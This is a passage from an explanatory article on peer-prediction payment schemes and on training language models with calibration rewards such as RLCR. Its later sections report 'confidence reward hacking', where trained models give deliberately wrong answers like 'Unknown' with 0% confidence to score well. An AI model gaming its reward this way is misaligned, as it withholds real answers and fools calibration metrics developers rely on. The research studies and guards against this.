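This problem is unavoidable if the shop compares each review with only one other. Honesty can be an equilibrium only if matching Tom's review pays Maya at least as much as contradicting it. When Tom writes "like", an honest Maya gets at most the payment for two likes, and when he writes "dislike", she gets at most the payment for two dislikes. Her average payment can't be higher than both, so at least one of the two uninformative equilibria pays as much as honesty. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings showed in 2009 that an organiser with four or more participants can avoid this problem by making each participant's payment depend on all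 the other reports.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, also find that honesty is typically not the equilibrium of peer prediction that pays the most. When there are two possible signals, they choose the scoring rule and modify the payments so that honesty does pay the most.

### Asking for a prediction as well

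A survey organiser rarely knows the probabilities that peer prediction needs. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed, gets that information from the respondents. Each gives her own answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. If she gives answer k and predicts shares y₁, …, yₘ, her score is

ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α × [x̄₁ ln(y₁/x̄₁) + … + x̄ₘ ln(yₘ/x̄ₘ)].

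Here x̄ₖ is the share who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and α is a positive number that the organiser chooses. The second part rewards her for predicting what she really expects. It is the logarithmic score for her prediction, averaged over all the answers, minus a term that she can't affect in a large survey. The first part is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted.

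Suppose thousands of kettle buyers answer honestly. Those who liked the kettle predict that 78% of answers will be "like", and those who didn't predict 66%. If the kettle is bad, 40% of buyers dislike it, while the average prediction is about 26%, so the first part of the score for "dislike" is ln(0.40/0.26), or 0.42. If the kettle is good, only 10% dislike it, while the average prediction is about 23%, so that part is −0.83. Maya thinks the kettle is bad with probability 0.8, so she expects 0.17 for an honest "dislike" and, by the same calculation, −0.12 for "like".

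Maya expects her own opinion to be surprisingly common, even though she knows it is a minority view. Because she disliked the kettle, she expects 34% of buyers to dislike it, whereas someone who liked it expects 22%. The average prediction will therefore tend to be lower than hers.

The reasoning depends on a shared prior, a very large number of respondents, and signals that are independent once the quality is known. Two people with different signals must also have different expectations about the other respondents. The organiser doesn't need to know any of the probabilities, but Waggoner and Chen note that without them the organiser may not know what the answers mean. The organiser can learn from the survey how many people disliked the kettle, but not how likely a disliked kettle is to be bad.

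If everyone writes "like" and predicts that 100% of people will do so, both parts of the score are zero. With honest answers, the first part averages 0.056 in this example and the second averages −0.056α. The average total score is therefore higher with honest answers than in this uninformative equilibrium when α is less than 1, and the same when α equals 1.

Jens Witkowski and David Parkes adapted the method in 2012 for as few as three people and two possible answers. Their *robust Bayesian truth serum*, as described in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025), takes the second person's prediction, moves it up a little if Maya reports "like" and down if she reports "dislike", and scores the result against the third person's answer with the Brier score. It also scores Maya's own prediction. Suppose the second person liked their kettle and predicts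 78% likes. If Maya liked hers too, the two opinions together give an 81% probability that the third person will like his, so she wants the prediction to go up. If she disliked hers, the probability is 68%, so she wants it to go down.

### Comparing answers across several tasks

If Maya and Tom review many products, the shop can measure how often their answers would match by chance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment in 2013 that subtracts this. Maya earns a dollar if her report on a kettle matches Tom's report on that kettle, and loses a dollar if it matches his report on a different product:

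payment = 1 if rᵢ = rⱼ, minus 1 if rᵢ = rₖ,

where rᵢ is Maya's report, rⱼ is Tom's on the same product, and rₖ is Tom's on the other one.

Suppose the other products have the same probabilities. If Maya dislikes her kettle and says so, she has a 34% chance of matching Tom on it and a 25% chance of matching him on the other product, so she expects to gain 9 cents. If she writes "like" instead, the chances are 66% and 75%, and she expects to lose 9 cents. If she likes the kettle, she expects to gain 3 cents by saying so and to lose 3 cents by lying. Honest reviewers earn 4.5 cents per product on average. If both always write "like", they match on every product and earn nothing.

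The shop doesn't have to know the probabilities, but it must assume that the products are alike beforehand, that reviewers treat them all in the same way, and that two people are more likely to share an opinion of the same product than of two different ones. Reviewers who both swap "like" and "dislike" earn the same as honest ones, so they have no reason to prefer the swap.

A more serious problem is that reviewers can base their answers on something easier to see, such as color. Suppose half the products are red, and Maya and Tom both write "like" for those and "dislike" for the rest. Their answers always match on the same product and match half the time on different products, so each earns 50 cents per product without trying any. Frongillo and colleagues mention the similar trick of grading an essay by its first word.

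In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue that a large class of peer-prediction methods fails when people can coordinate on such easily observed signals. If a trusted evaluator can check some items, they recommend paying people for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and a flat amount for the rest. This gives stronger incentives than combining peer prediction with checks, and it needs fewer checks. In the kettle shop, an employee who tried a few kettles would catch reviewers who judged by colour, and the shop wouldn't need to compare Maya's reviews with Tom's.

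#### More than two answers

With star ratings, exact matches are too strict a test, because a reviewer who gives four stars may expect a partner to give five. *Correlated agreement*, which Victor Shnayder and colleagues proposed in 2016, counts two ratings as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. In symbols, ratings a and b agree if

P(a, b) − P(a)P(b) > 0.

Maya earns a dollar if her rating and Tom's agree on a shared product, and loses a dollar if her rating of a second product agrees with his rating of a third. To decide which ratings count as agreeing, the organiser needs to know which ones tend to go together, or have enough past ratings to estimate this. Honest reports then earn at least as much on average as any other strategies, and strictly more than reports that ignore the products. But if four and five stars count as agreeing with exactly the same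 ratings, a reviewer earns the same by reporting either, and so has no financial incentive to report the correct one.

### Paying for information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck use a general principle to explain why such payments work. The *mutual information* between Maya's and Tom's reports measures how much one reveals about the other:

I = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of reports. It is zero if the reports are independent. Suppose the organiser pays Maya this amount. She produces her report from her own signal, so the report can't tell the organiser more about Tom's than the signal itself would. Lying, guessing and leaving out detail can only lower the mutual information or keep it the same. If both reviewers always write "like", they earn nothing.

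Estimating the mutual information accurately takes many tasks. In the kettle example it is only 0.007, which is hard to tell from zero with a few dozen reviews. Kong later found a version that needs just four tasks when there are two possible answers. The score for the first two tasks is 0 unless each reviewer gave one "like" and one "dislike". If both did, the score is 1 when they liked the same product and −1 when they liked different ones. The final score is this score times the score for the other two tasks, calculated the same way.

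The expected payment is the square of a number that is zero when the reports are unrelated. If Maya and Tom each use one strategy for all four tasks, no strategy gives Maya a higher expected payment than honesty, whatever Tom's strategy is. However, she rarely earns anything. When both reviewers are honest, the product is 1 in about 1.3% of cases, −1 in about 1.1%, and otherwise 0. At a dollar per point, Maya would earn a fifth of a cent on average for four honest reviews.

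| Method | What the organiser must know | Tasks | People | Pay when everyone gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Nothing | 1 | 2 | The maximum |
| Peer prediction | All the probabilities | 1 | 2 | At least as much as honesty, for one of the answers |
| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing, but reports must meet its assumptions | 1 | Very many | Less than honesty if α is below 1 |
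| Robust Bayesian truth serum | The same, with two possible answers | 1 | 3 | Can be more than honesty |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That shared opinions are more common than chance | 2 | 2 | Zero, less than honesty |
| Correlated agreement | Which answers go together | 3 | 2 | Zero, less than honesty |
| Four-task mutual information | Nothing, but tasks must be alike | 4 | 2 | Zero, less than honesty |

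### When opinions have more shades than the answers

All these calculations treat a reviewer's opinion as one of the permitted answers. In practice, a reviewer who passes an essay may have found it excellent or barely acceptable. Frongillo and colleagues show that this difference can make a mechanism fail even when it looks sound in theory.

In their main example, a grader's impression of an essay is its quality plus her own error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A teacher asks graders to write "pass" if their impression is above 0.1 and "fail" otherwise, and pays them for matching answers. If graders knew only whether their own impression was above or below 0.1, honesty would be an equilibrium, because a grader above 0.1 would expect her peer to agree with probability 64%, and a grader below it with probability 69%.

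But suppose everyone else uses a bar of 0.1 and a grader's impression is 0.11. She knows that half of any difference from the average is probably her own error, so she expects her peer's impression to be around 0.055. The chance that it is above 0.1 is 48%, so she does better to write "fail". Her best bar is 0.2. If the others foresee this, their best bar is 0.4, and it keeps doubling as graders anticipate each other. After five doublings the bar is 3.2 and only about 1% of essays pass, compared with 47% at the start. Frongillo and colleagues let only a few graders adjust at a time, but the bar still drifts until every essay fails. If it starts below zero, it drifts until every essay passes. A bar of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but even the smallest error starts the drift.

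The Dasgupta and Ghosh payment reverses this movement. From any finite starting point, the bar returns to zero, where graders pass half the essays. The reports therefore remain informative, but the teacher can't choose the standard. In this example, the robust Bayesian truth serum and the four-task method lead to the same bar. Frongillo and colleagues propose using correlated agreement to collect more detailed grades, then converting them to "pass" or "fail", which gives the teacher more stable bars to choose from.

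These results are mathematical and numerical, and haven't been tested with human graders. They also depend on impressions varying continuously. If essays fall into separate clusters, so that few graders are near the bar, matching can have stable informative equilibria too. An organiser who knows all the probabilities has another solution. Miller and colleagues prove that, when a product is either good or bad, peer prediction can elicit honest ratings on a scale of any length. The organiser divides the reviewer's probability that the product is good into equal bands, one for each rating, and uses the Brier score to score the forecast implied by the band's midpoint.

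### What people do when paid this way

Miller and colleagues argued that reviewers would probably settle on the honest equilibrium, because they can seldom communicate and many prefer to be truthful. *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), reported the first controlled online experiment on how people choose among the equilibria of peer prediction. Nearly 2,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk played 861 games.

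In the game, children visit a house on Halloween that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. Each player secretly received a sweet from the same house and reported its kind to a clown. The instructions said players could claim either kind and that the clown couldn't check. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player earned a dollar plus her average payment per round.

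Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules of this kind. The first paid a player $1.50 if they and a randomly chosen other player both claimed M&M's, $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and $0.10 or $0.30 if their claims differed. Honest play would have earned $0.91 on average. The second rule paid $1.50 for any match and $0.10 otherwise. The other two rules were for groups of four and used everyone's claims. One had no equilibrium in which all four gave the same answer, and the other paid $0.15 in such an equilibrium, compared with $0.50 for honesty. A fifth group received a flat $0.90 per round.

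| Payment | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in the honest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's pay most | About 46%, all claiming M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Plain matching | 36%, all claiming gummy bears | Under 4% |
| No equilibrium with identical claims | Under 5% in a three-to-one split, 11% close to random claims | None |
| Identical claims pay little | Under 2% | None |
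| Flat pay | Not applicable, as each person played alone | Not applicable, but two thirds of players were honest throughout |

The researchers classified the games with a statistical model that estimates each player's strategy from her sweets and claims. A simpler comparison of claims with equilibrium strategies gave almost the same results.

Players found the profitable agreements without talking. Under the first rule they earned an average of 1.13 dollars per round, 22 cents more than they would have earned by being honest. Under plain matching, both kinds of sweet paid the same, and players mostly settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Some said afterwards that they had chosen gummy bears on purpose. Removing the attractive agreements stopped coordination on them but didn't make players honest. More than half the players under the third rule used a strategy close to random,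 perhaps because the payments were hard to understand.

The comparison with flat pay doesn't isolate the effect of incentives. The flat-pay players were alone and saw nobody else's claims, so their honesty could be due to playing alone as well as to the lack of incentives. Looking at a sweet also took no effort, and Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit cases where being truthful takes much more effort than playing strategically. The repeated rounds also helped people coordinate, whereas most reviewers never meet the same partner twice.

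The Bayesian truth serum has done better in experiments. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which Leslie John and co-authors asked psychologists anonymously about questionable research practices. Respondents with truth-serum incentives admitted to more of them than a control group did. That suggests greater honesty, but nobody knew the true rates. Ray Weaver and Drazen Prelec could check honesty more directly in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013). They asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items were invented. Participants paid by their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate.

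Researchers have mostly relied on simulation to study the methods that use several tasks. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes calculated what various mechanisms would have paid for three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX. Payments varied least under correlated agreement. But students disagreed so often that careful grading would have earned them little more than careless grading under any of the mechanisms. The students weren't paid by these rules, so the data can't show how they would have graded if they had been.

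## Training a language model with a scoring rule as its reward

Peer prediction is meant for questions that have no answer key. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning on questions that have one, such as maths problems, because a program can mark each answer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Why right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing

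On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training makes guesses more common. Adam Kalai and co-authors used this argument to explain why models so often state falsehoods as facts. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, which is the probability it gives that its answer is right. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model states 99% or 10%. As a way of scoring stated confidence, this reward is like the flat fee for a weather forecast: it is proper but gives no reason to be exact.

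*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two paragraphs. Right-or-wrong marking raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but afterwards the model gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, was 0.37.

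The untrained model was even more overconfident on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.53, so the training didn't cause the problem there. But on six other sets of questions, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy hardly changed. Answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% were right only about 30% of the time.

### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' remedy is *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence q. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

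a − (q − a)².

The model's reward is the usual 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. With a stated confidence of 80%, a right answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected Brier score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², just as for a forecast of rain, and its expected reward for correctness is p. The total is

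p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence for any answer is therefore q = p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. If "Lyon" has a 60% chance of being right and "Dijon" has a 30% chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Adding a reward for correctness changes a language model's incentives because the model can make its own answer wrong. Without that reward, it can write "unknown" or gibberish and state a confidence of 0%, which is then perfectly accurate. A weather forecaster can't affect whether it rains, so adding an amount that depends only on the outcome never changes the forecaster's best report.

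Under the Brier score alone, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.25 on average, while a deliberate error with a confidence of 0% earns 0. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive to answer wrongly only if the reward is large enough. If the total reward is correctness minus twice the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, still less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

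The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer under five reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0 under all five.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | Brier score alone | Correctness minus twice Brier penalty | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
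| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With twice the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average whenever the best available answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the result *confidence reward hacking*. They point out that it may affect only some questions. If training also improves answers to easy questions, overall accuracy can rise and hide the problem.

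#### A test for any reward

Tan and colleagues give a right answer with confidence q a reward of f(q) and a wrong one g(q), where f and g can be any functions. They call the pair *non-hackable* if it meets three requirements: higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one, honest confidence must have the highest expected reward, and the expected reward for an honest answer must rise with its probability of being right.

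Their theorem reduces these requirements to two conditions. The first is that for some weight w(q), which is never negative,

f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q) and g′(q) = −q·w(q).

This is the condition for a smooth rule to be proper, and w is the weight that the rule puts on each decision threshold. The second condition is that f(0) ≥ g(0), so at 0% confidence a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. (If f or g has no value at 0, its limit there is used instead.) Under both conditions, honesty and effort are never worse than the alternatives, and they are strictly better if w is positive everywhere.

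The second condition is enough because of the tangent construction. If G(p) is the expected reward for an honest answer with probability p of being right, its slope at p is f(p) − g(p), the tangent's height at 1 minus its height at 0. As p rises, f can't fall and g can't rise, so the slope is smallest at 0, and the curve never slopes downwards if it doesn't do so there.

To check a proper rule, a developer therefore only has to compare the rewards at a confidence of 0%. Under RLCR, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so it just passes. Under the Brier score alone a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0, and the same is true with twice the Brier penalty. The logarithmic score gives a right answer minus infinity, so no finite bonus for correctness can make it pass. Damani and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rewards that add a fixed bonus to a proper score. (The derivative in their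 proof has some sign errors, but the condition they draw from it is correct.)

They recommend bounded scores for this reason, but only the penalty for being right with low confidence has to be bounded. An unbounded penalty for confident errors doesn't cause this problem. For example, one of Tan and colleagues' non-hackable rewards is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Both are 0 at 0% confidence. A wrong answer with 99% confidence scores about −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR, and the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

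### Which rewards models exploited

Tan and colleagues used different rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model of the same family, on four sets of questions. Two of the sets, BigMath and DeepMath, were maths problems. The others were HotpotQA and a version of it from which they had removed two paragraphs at random, so that some questions lacked the facts needed to answer them. The table gives the percentage of right answers after training.

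| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 | 65.7 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logarithmic score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 64.7 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier penalty | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 65.1 |
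| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 65.0 |

On all four sets, the model stopped giving right answers when it got no reward for correctness. With twice the Brier penalty, its accuracy on DeepMath fell to zero, even on the easy problems. On the modified HotpotQA, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which fits the theory that giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. By the end of some training runs, the model was giving replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%.

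The theory was less successful at predicting where exploitation would occur. The model solved only about a third of the hard BigMath problems, so many of them were probably below the 50% threshold, yet doubling the Brier penalty made almost no difference there. A model can therefore fail to learn deliberate errors in training even when they would earn a higher reward. Tan and colleagues leave to future work when models do learn them.

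A model can lose accuracy without exploiting its reward. The reward with the unlimited penalty for confident errors is non-hackable, but the model trained with it fell to 29.2% accuracy on hard DeepMath problems. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.05, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under right-or-wrong marking, so there may have been too little incentive to improve on difficult problems.

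Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic score in a simpler setting. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, or it could give the invalid answer "−1" with a confidence of 0%. When trained on correctness plus the logarithmic score, it answered "−1" almost every time and got nothing right, compared with 34.4% right when trained with RLCR.

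When they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, the model didn't collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% under RLCR. But they tested it on questions that came with both necessary paragraphs, whereas the relative losses in Tan and colleagues' experiment were largest on hard questions. A model that had learned to give up only when paragraphs were missing could have passed this test.

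The usual measures of calibration can't detect this kind of exploitation. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with right-or-wrong marking and continued training it with the Brier score alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy was 0.00, but its ECE and Brier penalty were also 0.00, which is the best possible value for both. Developers therefore need to check accuracy as well, including separately for hard questions.

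#### Choosing which errors cost more

The weight of a non-hackable reward determines whether it penalizes overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues built a series of rewards that range from one extreme to the other. A reward with the most weight at low thresholds penalizes overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount, and one with the most weight at high thresholds does the reverse. RLCR has a constant weight, so it penalizes the two equally.

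A model that perfectly maximised any of the strictly non-hackable rewards would state honest confidences. The trained models didn't, and those whose rewards penalised overconfidence only lightly tended to be more overconfident than the rest. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, which often broke the required answer format.

Tan and colleagues also divided the logarithmic score by about 5.3 before adding it to the correctness reward. This makes the score non-hackable as long as the confidence can't go below about 0.5%. With this version, accuracy stayed close to that of right-or-wrong marking on all four sets.

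### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two necessary paragraphs and another third lacked both, so that the training data would include questions the model was unlikely to answer correctly. The model generated 32 responses to each question, and training favoured those with higher rewards than the others. Each response had to contain the model's reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence.

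The table compares the results on complete HotpotQA questions and on six sets of trivia, maths, science and common-sense questions that the model hadn't trained on. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on unfamiliar sets | ECE on unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
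| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong marking | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error to an ECE of 0.21. That is still large, because it means the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

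An ECE of 0.03 doesn't show that the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that gave every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 62% would be almost perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who always says 30%, and its average Brier penalty would be about 0.24. The trained model's penalty was 0.37 after right-or-wrong marking and 0.21 after RLCR, so always giving 62% would have achieved about four fifths of the improvement.

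RLCR did make the model's confidence somewhat informative about whether an individual answer was right. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It was 0.50 after right-or-wrong marking, no better than chance, and 0.69 after RLCR. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each vote by its confidence also gave more accurate results than a simple majority vote.

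On unfamiliar questions, the right constant confidence level would differ from one set to another. One set was so easy that every method got about 90% of it right, so the model that was always highly confident seemed well calibrated there, but only by coincidence.

Both the reward and the written analysis improved calibration, but the reward had the larger effect. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses became less than half as long. Asking the other model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer who wants short responses can therefore leave out the analysis and keep most of the benefit.

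Results were similar on three sets of maths problems. ECE was 0.26 after right-or-wrong marking and 0.10 after RLCR, and accuracy was about 73% in both cases.

#### Other models and larger ones

The gain varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 after right-or-wrong marking and 0.09 after RLCR. The gap was much smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, at 0.36 and 0.23, although its ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.29 to 0.17. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in each case.

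The largest model that Damani and colleagues trained, Qwen3-8B, is small by current standards. Wu and colleagues offer an indirect comparison with larger models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems and asked several large models from 2025, which had no such training, for their confidence. On 100 very hard problems, the small model had a calibration error of 0.18 after training with the same reward as RLCR, compared with 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both large models solved far more of the problems.

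Size alone doesn't make a model well calibrated, but we can't tell from this comparison what the reward would do to a large model. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models are more likely to exploit a faulty reward, so a reward that is only slightly hackable may be riskier in large models than it appeared in the experiments on small ones.

### Averaging over risk thresholds

Users differ in how much they mind a wrong answer. Kalai and co-authors propose giving the model a threshold t and using it to set the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

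Wu and colleagues tried this as a training method, with a random threshold in each prompt, but it failed. The model refused to answer at about the same rate whatever the threshold was, and it refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer is not penalized.

They then had the model state a confidence and left the threshold out of the prompt. The training program calculates what the response would earn at each possible threshold t. If the confidence is at least t, the answer earns 1 if right or −1 if wrong. Otherwise the program treats the model as having declined to answer, which earns 2t − 1. The reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

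Suppose the model states a confidence of 60%. If its answer is right, it earns 1 at the thresholds below 0.6 and an average of 0.6 at those above, so the reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. If the answer is wrong, the reward is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.36. RLCR gives the same two rewards, and the two methods agree at every other confidence too. Averaging over the thresholds in this way is Schervish's construction again, with the same weight on every threshold. A practical reason to ask for a number instead of a refusal is that each user can then choose a threshold without retraining the model.

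Giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a reward similar to the logarithmic score, with the most extreme confidences cut off. In tests on two sets of competition problems, this reward increased the ratio of right to wrong answers more when the model declined to answer whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Weighting all thresholds equally gave slightly lower calibration error.

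On one of those sets, equal weights gave a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 0.22 and 70.5% under right-or-wrong marking. Wu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 afterwards, but it answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so its average stated confidence was still roughly 50%. This result only partly supports their conclusion that calibration is a skill that carries over to new subjects.

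### When supervised training is enough

Reinforcement learning is useful when nobody can say in advance which words the model should write. But if someone has already marked a set of existing answers, a model can learn to predict those marks through ordinary supervised training, with the Brier or logarithmic score as its loss.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with the confidence that a model writes out. Before a language model writes the next piece of text, it computes a probability for each possible piece. They take the probabilities of the numbers from 0 to 100 at the point where the model is about to state its confidence. If rᵢ is the probability of writing i, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1, the loss is

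r₀(a − 0)² + r₁(a − 0.01)² + … + r₁₀₀(a − 1)².

This loss is the average Brier penalty over all the confidences the model might state. The expected penalty grows with the distance between the stated confidence and the probability p that the answer is right, so the loss is lowest when the model always writes the whole percentage closest to p. If p is 0.667, that is 67%.

The answer is already fixed when the training program computes this loss, so the model can't lower the loss by giving a worse answer. The method is also cheap. Li and colleagues used 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The results depended heavily on the model:

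| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | HotpotQA ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The loss is the same in all three cases, so a proper loss doesn't guarantee a calibrated model after a short training run. Supervised training can also teach a model to estimate whether another model's answers are right. Li and colleagues trained Llama to do this for GPT-4o's answers. Llama's ECE averaged 0.10 over five sets of questions, compared with 0.16 for the confidences GPT-4o itself stated.

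Damani and colleagues' classifier is another supervised method, and it came close to RLCR. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07, against 0.03 for RLCR, and both scored 0.10 on maths. The classifier was better at separating right from wrong maths answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. But it requires training and running a second large model, and its error on unfamiliar questions was somewhat higher.

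Some reinforcement learning methods already train a predictor of this kind. They use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the reward a response will earn, and train it to minimise the squared error. If the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the critic's estimate is a probability of being right, and its loss is the Brier penalty. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on very hard maths problems, the critic's calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for confidences trained with the RLCR reward. On SimpleQA, the critic's error was higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.46 for the RLCR confidences.

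A developer who is satisfied with a model's answers and only needs probabilities for them should therefore try supervised training first. RLCR makes more sense when the answers also need to improve, or when the model should explain its doubts in the same response. As an intermediate option, Damani and colleagues applied the Brier score only to the analysis and the confidence, so it couldn't change the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and ECE was 0.08.

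Whichever method a developer chooses, the model is trained to report the probability that its answer will be marked right. The HotpotQA training marked an answer right only if it matched the reference text exactly. A well-trained model's confidence is then the probability of an exact match, which may be lower than the probability that the answer is correct.

### Several answers, each with a probability

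RLCR trains a model to give one answer and the probability that it is right. A doctor may also want to know the alternatives. If a model gives tuberculosis a probability of 40%, it matters whether the other 60% is mostly pneumonia or is spread over twenty diseases.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list several different answers in one response and give each a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, each squared error is divided by three, while each right answer still earns a full point. A right answer with a confidence of 0% therefore earns 1 − 1/3, while a wrong answer with the same confidence earns 0, so the reward easily passes Tan and colleagues' test.

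If only one answer can be right, a separate reward for correct formatting requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1. RLCR has no such check. When Damani and colleagues asked their model the same question many times, its confidences in conflicting answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, but to more than 1 on unfamiliar questions.

Puri and colleagues asked for three possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, comparing a single list from the new method with three separate responses from ordinary RLCR. All the diagnoses in the new method's lists were different, compared with only half of those from ordinary RLCR. The average number of correct diagnoses rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on their measure, and the lists took about 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. On HotpotQA questions with missing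 paragraphs, the new method's first answer was slightly more accurate, at 19% against 17%.

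## Testing whether a model's stated probability is truthful

An agent that has a belief and reports whatever maximises its expected score will report that belief truthfully under a strictly proper rule. A trained language model may not be such an agent, because training only favours outputs that scored well and never compares the stated probability with a belief.
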